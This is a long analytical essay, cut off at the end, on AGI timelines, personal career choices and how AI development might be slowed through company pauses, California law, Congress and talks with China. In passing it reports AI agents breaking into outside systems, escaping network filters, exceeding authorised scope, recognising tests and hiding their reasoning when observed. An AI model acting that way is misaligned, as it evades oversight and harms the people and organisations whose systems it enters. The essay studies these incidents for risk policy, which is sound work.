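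The number of people doing work that would help by a given date may matter more, though, than the size of the whole field. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord writes that professionals in the field are already hedging strongly against early transformative AI. If most of them choose projects aimed at 2028, another such project may add less than one aimed at 2040, even though the field will be larger by then. Kidd likewise asks readers to consider what would happen if everyone followed his method. Another commenter worried that if many newcomers started doctorates, the field would produce less research in the meantime.

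An early date could also leave too little time to change anything. Suppose a piece of work raises the odds of a good outcome by 10 per cent. If the chance of success was 50 per cent, it rises by about 2.4 percentage points. If the chance was only 5 per cent, it rises by about half a point, so the same work does about a fifth as much good. The gain is also small if success is nearly certain. So people who think AGI in 2028 could go either way should expect early work to do much more good than people who think the outcome is almost certain, good or bad.

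Pessimism about early dates can therefore justify opposite plans. Someone who expects companies to race and alignment to be very hard may conclude that an early AGI is hopeless and concentrate on later dates, or may look for one of the few actions that could change those conditions. Jurkovic argues for the second response. He thinks that in many cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe will require a pause or aggressive pacing within six to 12 months. He also thinks that most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that won't pay off in that time. If he is right, the few projects that could bring about such a slowdown could do far more good than other work aimed at early dates, and an average estimate of the value of that work would be misleading.

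*Views on when AGI comes* puts more weight on the distant future. It argues that AGI isn't very likely to come very soon, so people should also do work that would save humanity if it came in 20 or 50 years. A longer period allows many kinds of project that can't succeed in three years. In the formula, this raises the amount of finished work, not the leverage of each unit, and adjusting both would count the same point twice. This is an easy mistake to make. For example, a newcomer who lacks the skills to help by 2028 should enter a low figure for finished work, but shouldn't also lower the leverage of that period.

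But newcomers may underestimate what they can do. Commenters on Kidd's post said that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, generally with some background in machine learning, and that governance and outreach offered quicker ways to help than research. In the example, someone with a 20 per cent chance of an early date would have to finish four units of work in the early period, instead of two, before taking the job became better than starting the degree. A newcomer can get some evidence of how much they could do by trying a short project before committing to several years of study.

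The formula leaves out the value of what people learn from this kind of trial. As another commenter pointed out, planning as if one date were certain gives people no reason to gather evidence about the date or their own abilities. Someone who takes a job for a year learns how good they are at it and sees another year of AI progress before deciding on a degree. The formula could include this by treating "take the job, then reconsider" as a separate plan.

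If people can predict which way their forecast will move next, they should change it now, but recent history gives them little basis for such a prediction. When people discussed Kidd's post, forecast dates had mostly been getting earlier, and one commenter suggested allowing for further moves in the same direction. That made sense if forecasters kept responding too weakly to the evidence. But anyone who did this at the end of 2024 would have seen Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project move their dates later before moving them earlier again.

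*Enough about AI timelines* argues that most updates don't matter to anyone with a strong plan, and that a plan that depends on every small change is probably too fragile. The example supports this for small revisions. If the chance of an early date falls from 50 to 40 per cent, part-time study becomes a better choice than the job, but keeping the job loses only about 2 per cent of the available value. If the chance falls to 20 per cent, keeping the job loses about 19 per cent. A change as large as the AI Futures Project's in November is worth recalculating for, but a shift of a few months in someone's median estimate usually isn't.

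## Whether companies stop when their own evidence says stop

A failed safety case or an employee's warning protects nobody if the company trains the model anyway. The value of both depends on how likely the company is to stop when its own evidence is against continuing, and on how long it would stop.

If reviewers recognised 80 per cent of dangerous models and the company stopped work on a quarter of those, 20 per cent of dangerous models would be stopped. Raising the recognition rate to 90 per cent with better tests would add only 2.5 percentage points, while persuading the company to stop work on half of the models they recognised would add 20. These numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks companies rarely stop has reason to worry less about the quality of the tests and more about who can act on the results.

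### The rules the companies wrote

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from the measures it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry measures.

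An appendix on competitors still contains promises to delay, which apply to "highly capable" models. For now, Anthropic defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
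| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The list omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic promises no delay in that case. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. Even if it does, its promise lasts only while its lead is significant, which limits a solo pause to a few months at most.

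Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, even if its scaling policy doesn't require a pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Rodriguez gives the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which seems to be a loose paraphrase and leaves out all four conditions. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides for itself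 whether it has met them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to capabilities it rates Critical, the highest level. OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for hacking on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | What followed |
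|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Hacking ability seen in tests | General release of Mythos Preview | About two months | Public release of a model of the same class |
| OpenAI, July and August | A break-in by its agents | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Release of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by its models during tests | Higher-risk training tasks and outside hacking tests | Several weeks for the training tasks | Release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
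| OpenAI, September | An agent's escape from network restrictions | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Unclear, but probably under eight weeks | Release of GPT-6.2 by 19 November |
| OpenAI, late September | Poor results in internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI shelved the model | Release of GPT-6.2 by 19 November |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks | A planned start in January |

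OpenAI first paused training after its agents attacked and broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios reports that Altman had said by 30 July that the breach forced the pause, but OpenAI didn't give details of a two-week pause until mid-August (Kahn 2026, Fortune newsletter, 18 August). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning that prepared models for release, while the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Rodriguez instead attributes the longer hold to the discovery that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Both explanations may be correct. OpenAI kept using its chips when it restricted work on Astra in August, and extra computing power for other models offset most of the reduction.

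Anthropic paused some of its training in August 2026, after its models had gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks used in that kind of training. Other training continued, and according to The Indian Express, in August or September Anthropic finished one of the unreleased models included in METR's study.

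On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It released new models within eight weeks, which almost certainly required resuming at least some of this work.

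Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is more encouraging than the other OpenAI cases, because the company acted on a test result and gave up a release it had planned for the following month. But holding back a release doesn't stop a company from using a model internally to build the next one.

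Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from the general public had the same limit. The company withheld the model because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Anthropic, says that a group on Discord gained access on the first day. By 9 June Anthropic was offering the public Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

### What they released anyway

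Rodriguez reports that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. This is her summary, not the testers' wording, and it doesn't mean they had found Astra dangerous. They couldn't tell because both of their main methods had become unreliable. Astra often recognised tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

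If the burden of proof is on the company, "we can't tell" is a reason to wait. OpenAI went ahead with some precautions. It started with selected customers and, as Axios reported that month, reserved the strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of testers. It also called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Rodriguez finds that claim hard to accept because the model could recognise so many of the tests behind it.

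The release of GPT-6.2 makes it harder to judge the decision to shelve GPT-6.1. By 19 November, less than eight weeks after news of that decision, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz reports that the new Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and was three points behind it on another index. A careful company should fix a fault and then release a better model, but to judge whether OpenAI did so, outsiders need to know whether GPT-6.2 passed the same tests that GPT-6.1 failed. OpenAI could also have changed the tests or accepted a smaller improvement.

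Anthropic's conduct looks inconsistent for a different reason. On 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Ten days later the company released Opus 5.5, and on 9 November it released its most powerful models yet, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with Mythos limited to approved organisations. Between those releases, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Dianne Penn, a senior product manager at the company, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

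Her distinction is fair, since Amodei was mainly asking for the whole industry to slow down. Most of the period METR measured came before his essay, so its estimate can't show whether Anthropic slowed afterwards. But anyone who expected Anthropic to go first, as it had with embedded evaluators, had to wait until the end of November.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI research that roughly doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the company's internal speed of progress and where it stood against its own rules. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he also promised new steps on safety and security.

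The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat, METR also found that the public version of the report understated how much progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

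On 10 November, in an amendment to its share-sale prospectus, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with a document from the day before, in which Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". He points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. It was unclear in early December whether the report McCandlish had promised had appeared, but Anthropic had already answered the report's most important question in the amendment.

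Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the February wording, the company plans stronger security research, records of all critical development work, systematic alignment assessments and a published risk report with outside review. It must delay only in the situations listed in the policy's appendix. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives one reason for this change. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could mean very expensive precautions or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that it had reached one. The new policy may have made it easier for the company to be candid in November, but its admission also had fewer automatic consequences.

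Anthropic did, however, delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved it from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios). According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that the company had raised the standard it must meet before training its next generation of models.

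Anthropic also held back new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued, and that Anthropic would postpone pretraining again if its precautions were still inadequate in January. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

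Some critics think Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Freedom Bunker reports that the company had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its prospectus in late October, and had said it was meant to protect the weights from theft. That makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the explanation for Amodei's essay, but a company running late could have given the same one. METR's six researchers inside Anthropic might be able to find out whether the company could have begun training in November, and their answer would be better evidence than either side's account.

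### Whether a company can afford to stop alone

Anthropic defends its weaker promise in the February policy by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Rodriguez explains that automation makes this worse. If a rival's AI can do all its research, the rival might make as much progress during a one-month pause as it would in several months at today's pace.

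This is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but a much weaker one against a short pause. A six-week stop uses up half of a three-month lead, which is a lot to give up, but OpenAI interrupted important training twice in the summer and autumn and still had one of the strongest models in November. The companies' experience suggests that they can stop for weeks and remain competitive, but none of them has tested this for a year.

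The argument also fails if the next model is likely to escape its developer's control, since there is no benefit in being the first to build it. Amodei accepts this, writing that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. He would also like to know whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. The answer would show whether Amodei objects only to pausing alone or is continuing mainly for reasons other than competition.

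Other critics doubt that the companies want to slow down at all. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says of Anthropic's June proposal for a global way to slow or pause AI, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He says the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

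Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, is less hostile. He told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were "a good first step", but that the industry needs predictable pacing that others can verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Amodei largely agrees that voluntary action is not enough, since one company that refuses to take precautions could endanger everyone. If companies can't sustain a pause alone, that doesn't excuse them from stopping, but it is a reason to require all of them to stop under the same conditions.

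### What would settle the matter

In 2026, companies were willing to interrupt training for weeks after incidents that outsiders knew about or were likely to discover. They also sometimes withheld a model because of test results. Anthropic's November delay shows that a company may postpone a major training run even without a public incident. But each company chose what to stop, decided when to resume and kept most of its other work going. No company stopped for many months for lack of a convincing argument that its next model would be safe.

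Anthropic's decision in January could be much better evidence if the company states beforehand what its precautions must achieve and outside evaluators check whether they do. The decision will be informative mainly if the evaluators find that the company hasn't met its standard, because starting the run after meeting it would reveal little about whether the company would otherwise have stopped.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Anthropic would stop because of an argument alone. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much different events should change that figure.

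| Event | Probability if it would stop on an argument alone | Probability if it wouldn't | New estimate that it would |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short pause after a public break-in | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| It fails its own standard in January and postpones training again | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| It fails its own standard in January and starts training | 40% | 90% | 16% |

A short pause after a break-in barely changes the estimate, because even a company that cares mainly about its reputation would probably pause. A second postponement would be more convincing if a rival had just released a better model and no new incident had occurred, and more convincing still if it lasted until the evaluators were satisfied. OpenAI would provide similar evidence if one of its own safety reviewers rejected a training run that nobody outside the company knew about, and the run stayed stopped until the company had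 answered the objection.

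## Which decisions could slow development within a year

If companies rarely stop for long voluntarily, people who expect AGI very soon need to know who else could slow development, and how quickly. Jurkovic gives the most specific answer in his November post. He puts the deadline for a pause or aggressive pacing six to 12 months away, between mid-May and mid-November 2027, because he expects AI to automate much of AI research that year. On this view, a campaign that doesn't slow development until 2028 is too late.

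He advises non-technical people, and perhaps many technical ones, to choose one of three campaigns:

- persuading companies to pause or slow down without waiting for a government;
- getting California to pass a law or issue an executive order that slows development;
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, but only if the next six months bring an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

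His technical advice mostly serves the same goal. He wants outside researchers to measure AI progress, the automation of research and how companies divide their computing power, because nobody can run a pause without those figures. He also wants them to gather evidence of danger by working inside the companies to investigate incidents, misalignment and hidden capabilities, with as much access and staff time as they need from company employees. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on alignment and control, especially for the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

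The plan depends on his dates, but also on whether any of these decisions can really happen in time.

| Route | Who decides | What it needs | Earliest effect | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its executives and board | Willingness to lose ground to rivals | Days | Competition |
| Several companies | The executives of each | An agreement, probably with government permission | Weeks or months | Antitrust law, or one company that refuses |
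| California | Legislature and governor | A new law, then a decision to use it | Spring or summer 2027 | The calendar and the courts |
| Congress | Both houses and the president | The president's signature, or two thirds of both houses | Soon after a major incident | The veto |
| United States and China | The two presidents | A way to check compliance | Unclear | Distrust |

### Persuading a company

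A company's executives can stop a training run the day they decide to, but the company may lose customers, investors and researchers to rivals, as Rodriguez points out. An agreement among the companies would reduce that risk but could break antitrust law.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a way around both problems. One company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, and perhaps stopped smaller capability experiments too. It defines the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than writing a definition for the whole industry, and moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If its rivals don't follow, it starts training again. A company that sets a review after six weeks risks only about six weeks of its lead. It probably also avoids most of the antitrust difficulty, because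 it has made no agreement with a competitor.

Irving was replying to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander supports a global pause but opposes telling companies to stop and worried employees to quit regardless of what rival companies do. According to Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen. He also thinks that many of the futures that turn out well depend on companies whose staff take alignment seriously, so the chances of a good outcome without a pause get worse if those people leave. Mowshowitz replies that someone who helps to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that resignations with a public warning have clearly worked.

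Alexander's objection is strong against a blanket call to resign, but it hardly applies to Irving's version, in which safety staff stay and the company can resume. The nearest test is Anthropic's decision about its next model in January. A campaign could ask the company to extend that delay by a fixed period and invite the other companies to match it, a much smaller request than stopping indefinitely.

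### California's plan

California is home to several of the leading companies and already has a frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year have extra duties, including publishing safety frameworks, but the law doesn't let the state set the standard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 that would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes how he changed his mind in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the public alarm that followed Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He ordered state agencies to propose tougher rules by 16 November.

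The resulting plan, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came from the state's Government Operations Agency, its emergency services office and four outside experts. Newsom presented it on 18 November. In an announcement published by Random Lengths News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), he proposes that the state set baseline standards for training, development and deployment. The other main recommendations follow.

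**Shutdown orders.** Under a proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, companies would have to show that they can shut their models down, and test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. If a company didn't act, officials could order a shutdown, but they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control. The order would take effect at once, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed.

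**Licensed evaluators** would assess each large developer continuously and give the state their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke an evaluator's licence for lack of independence or skill, and might assign evaluators instead of letting companies hire them. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, had told the state senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

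**The plan would require companies to report incidents within two days.** The current limit for most incidents is 15 days. Companies would also have to report any loss of control. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a loss of control currently counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified.

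The state could require companies to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. It could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

Of these four, only the cap is designed to slow progress before an emergency. Shutdown orders deal with a danger that has already appeared, and officials learn about it from reports. The evaluators could slow a company indirectly, because it would have to prove that it complies with the standards. Wiblin explains that a court could forbid further development until the company did so. That would be a far stronger threat than the fines in SB 53, which are at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's heavier duties.

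A cap on the share of computing power used by AI systems doing research also weakens as companies grow. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and gives 40 to these systems. A 20 per cent cap halves that to 20. If the company doubles its total in a year, 20 per cent is 40 units again, and better algorithms will make each unit more productive. The state would have to lower the percentage regularly or limit the amount instead.

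The cap is also the part of the plan most likely to be dropped. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, welcomed the plan and promised to act on standards, independent verification, incident reports and shutdown powers, but Wiblin notes that he didn't mention the cap. CalMatters quotes a response in which Anthropic praised the discussion of independent evaluation and made no commitment on the rest.

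### The calendar in Sacramento

The plan has no legal force until legislators pass it, and they can start proposing bills on 7 December. A California law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028, after Jurkovic's window closes and close to his median date for superintelligence.

Legislators have two ways to go faster. An urgency measure takes effect on the day the governor signs it, but it needs two thirds of each house. Democrats hold more than that, though a few of them could then demand weaker rules in exchange for their votes. The governor can also call a special session, but Becerra would first have to decide that the subject deserves one. A law passed there needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

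Even then, a law that permits a cap does not slow development until officials impose one. The table assumes that legislators finish on 31 March 2027. In the fourth column, officials need six months after the law takes effect to hire staff, collect the first figures and choose a limit. In the last column, they need only two months because they prepared in advance.

| How the law passes | Votes needed | In force | First cap, unprepared | First cap, prepared |
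|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | Simple majority | January 2028 | July 2028 | March 2028 |
| Special session | Simple majority | End of June 2027 | End of December 2027 | End of August 2027 |
| Urgency measure | Two thirds | 31 March 2027 | End of September 2027 | End of May 2027 |

With these hypothetical delays, a cap passed in a special session and carried out by prepared officials takes effect a month sooner than one passed as an urgency measure and carried out by unprepared officials. Preparing officials can therefore save as much time as winning the extra votes for an urgency measure, and it doesn't require legislators to weaken the law.

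California's existing timetable for evaluators is much slower. Laws that Newsom signed in September create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary licence for the most qualified. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that auditors don't have to register until 2029 and that companies don't have to hire one. Newsom's order brought some deadlines forward by about a year, but that still wouldn't be soon enough for Jurkovic. There also aren't enough qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth.

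The companies could also sue. Wiblin expects them to argue that the rules restrict free speech, that California is regulating beyond its borders, or that the shutdown power denies them due process. He doubts they could escape the rules by moving, because they can't relocate their researchers within months and the law could cover companies that merely do business in the state.

The chance of a timely cap is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that California passes a strong law in 2027, a 40 per cent chance that the law includes the cap, a 50 per cent chance that it takes effect in time, a 70 per cent chance that it survives in court and a 50 per cent chance that officials use it. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the overall chance is only about 4 per cent. Doubling the chance that the cap stays in the bill, from 40 to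 80 per cent, would double the overall chance. Few people are likely to be focusing on that clause, so working on it may be a better use of a campaigner's time than general support for the law.

### Congress and the veto

In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 senators to overcome a filibuster. That seems achievable for a bill on AI, because several Republican senators already want tougher rules. But President Trump opposes tougher rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

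Wiblin suggests that Congress could still attach measures to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill, though he mainly has in mind funding for a federal AI regulator. He says it could also question company staff under oath about unpublished safety tests, current training runs and the evidence that automating research is safe. Finally, it could pass measures that both parties like, such as forbidding companies to keep training more powerful models until they can stop China from stealing the weights.

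That last idea could slow development more than its supporters expect. Greenblatt thought no company was likely to reach such security within four years, so a strict version would amount to a long pause. The companies would presumably fight for a looser standard, and whether the law changed anything would depend on its wording.

Some legislators seem ready to go further. Mowshowitz relays an observer's account of a Senate hearing on rogue AI, in which every senator present wanted new legislation and much stricter liability, and one asked whether Congress should make recursive self-improvement illegal. This is one person's impression of a small group, and it doesn't show that 67 senators would vote for a slowdown.

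Wiblin guesses that only another shock, at least as great as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, would change Trump's mind or produce a majority large enough to override him. He therefore wants some people to draft good legislation now. After a serious incident, he expects furious voters, legislators who know little about AI, and pressure to do something simple, possibly under the slogan "ban superintelligence". A bill drafted beforehand could define what the ban covers and when it ends.

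### An agreement with China

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for discussing incidents, Axios reported. The channel could help after an accident, when each side might suspect the other of an attack. But a dialogue doesn't limit development, and the two governments seem more likely to prepare for an agreement than to reach one within a year.

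80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* lists ways in which a United States that had decided to slow down could get China to do the same. The US could share technical evidence of the danger, relax export controls on chips, or threaten to race ahead if China refused. As a last resort, it could sabotage Chinese projects. That would be very dangerous, because Jurkovic's 2024 estimate of the risk of nuclear war rested mostly on the tension AGI could cause. Relaxing export controls would conflict with Amodei's wish to keep chips out of China, so an administration would have to choose between a larger lead and an agreement.

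### What voters say, and how much it matters to them

Polls suggest that most Americans would welcome a slowdown, although the results depend on what pollsters ask.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 67% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| Should the government keep AI safety rules even if they slow development? | About 80% yes, including almost 80% of Republicans |
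| How likely is it that AI could threaten humanity's survival? | 64% very or somewhat likely |
| How likely is widespread job loss from AI within five to ten years? | 80% very or somewhat likely |

The first two results come from Wiblin and the others from the pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes. The questions are paraphrased, and none is about a pause. Someone can want to keep safety rules without wanting development to stop, and "could threaten" is a weak claim to agree with. Mowshowitz also cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development, but that figure combines support for two quite different policies.

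Politicians can also learn little from agreement about how people will vote. When Shor ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters that autumn, AI came 22nd, roughly level with crime, even after gaining as much importance in one week as in the whole previous year. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth largest cause of the swing against the Republicans in November. AI may have become more important to voters by election day, or Wiblin may simply have a different idea of what drives votes.

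Because of this gap, 80,000 Hours strongly emphasizes making AI a priority for people who already agree. It argues that a government whose top concern was AI risk could easily stop the race, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and the chips come from a handful of factories. A campaign that persuades supporters to contact their representatives may therefore achieve more than one that tries to change opinions.

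### How a campaign can backfire

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht worries that many employees of frontier AI companies will become rich when their companies go public, and that some will spend the money on AI safety politics in ways that backfire. If all of it goes through a few conspicuous groups, he expects opponents to organise against them and candidates to avoid talking about AI safety.

Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a draft by House members Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into stronger federal ones and, in return, overridden many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft but accepts that it probably would never have passed. He worries that other politicians will conclude that proposing a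 compromise on AI safety gets them attacked. Nobody can count the politicians who kept quiet for this reason, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The federal and Californian routes can also conflict, since a federal compromise like this one might cancel the state's cap.

In a second essay, *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that pressure for control may lead frightened governments to hand AI to intelligence agencies or political appointees, who could then use it to entrench their own power. He wants civilian agencies, legislators and outside bodies to share control. California's plan has some of these checks, through court review and licensed evaluators, but a secret arrangement between the White House and a company would have none.

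Campaigners also lack a broad public base. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, even though many in the city are hostile to technology companies. It recommends joining forces with people who worry about jobs, surveillance and cyberattacks. But *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that rules governments adopt for other reasons can make it harder to pass later rules against extreme risks, and that talk of a powerful technology can encourage governments to invest in it.

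The two can be partly reconciled. Coalition members can support a measure such as rapid incident reports, each for their own reasons, while disagreeing about everything else. The coalition will be much less useful for defending a technical cap on research computing, because hardly anyone outside AI safety has asked for one.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry too much about these risks. In her view, too much regulation would do far less harm than too little, clumsy rules would mostly slow AI down, and society would be unlikely to forget how to restart something so valuable. Her argument is persuasive if the danger is as near as Jurkovic believes. Leicht's second concern remains, however, because a badly designed rule could concentrate power without slowing AI down.

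### If AGI comes in 2030 instead

A campaign designed for AGI arriving in 2027 may be a poor one if it arrives in 2030. Someone who expects the later date could accept California's ordinary timetable, which needs only a simple majority and leaves time to write better rules. They could also wait for a different president, because Trump's term ends in January 2029. And they would be hurt more by a campaign that uses up its money and credibility in one year.

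Much of the preparation is the same for 2027 and 2029. Any law that limits automated research needs a definition of AI research that companies can't avoid by renaming their projects, and people can test draft definitions now against a willing company's records. Evaluators need training whichever year the state first requires them. Lawyers can strengthen the shutdown power against a court challenge before anyone files one, and a bill written for use after a disaster needs only occasional revision to stay current.

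Jurkovic would probably reply that preparation alone doesn't slow anything, and somebody still has to persuade a governor or a chief executive in the next few months. He is right, but far fewer people can persuade them well than can help with the preparation. Someone who already knows legislators in Sacramento or has the trust of executives at a frontier company has good reason to drop slower work for a year. Those who would need most of that year to meet such people should probably write definitions or train as evaluators instead.

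## What one person can do with work, study and money

People who expect AGI soon have reason to act quickly on their job, studies and savings. Because the date is uncertain, they also have reason to avoid choices that are hard to undo. Many useful steps are both quick and easy to reverse, so it makes sense to start with those.

| Choice | How to undo it | Cost if AGI comes late | A version that is easier to undo |
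|---|---|---|---|
| Take an evening course or apply for jobs | Stop | Some free time | None needed |
| Work every evening and weekend | Rest, possibly for months | Exhaustion | A fixed limit on hours |
| Tell everyone that AGI will arrive by 2028 | Admit the mistake | Lost trust | Give a probability and say what would change it |
| Leave a job | Find another, perhaps at lower pay | Lost income and seniority | Unpaid leave or a temporary transfer |
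| Leave a degree | Apply again, and perhaps pay again | Lost training | A leave of absence with a written right to return |
| Live on loans or retirement savings | Repay or save for years | Debt and a poorer old age | Cheaper living and a fixed spending limit |

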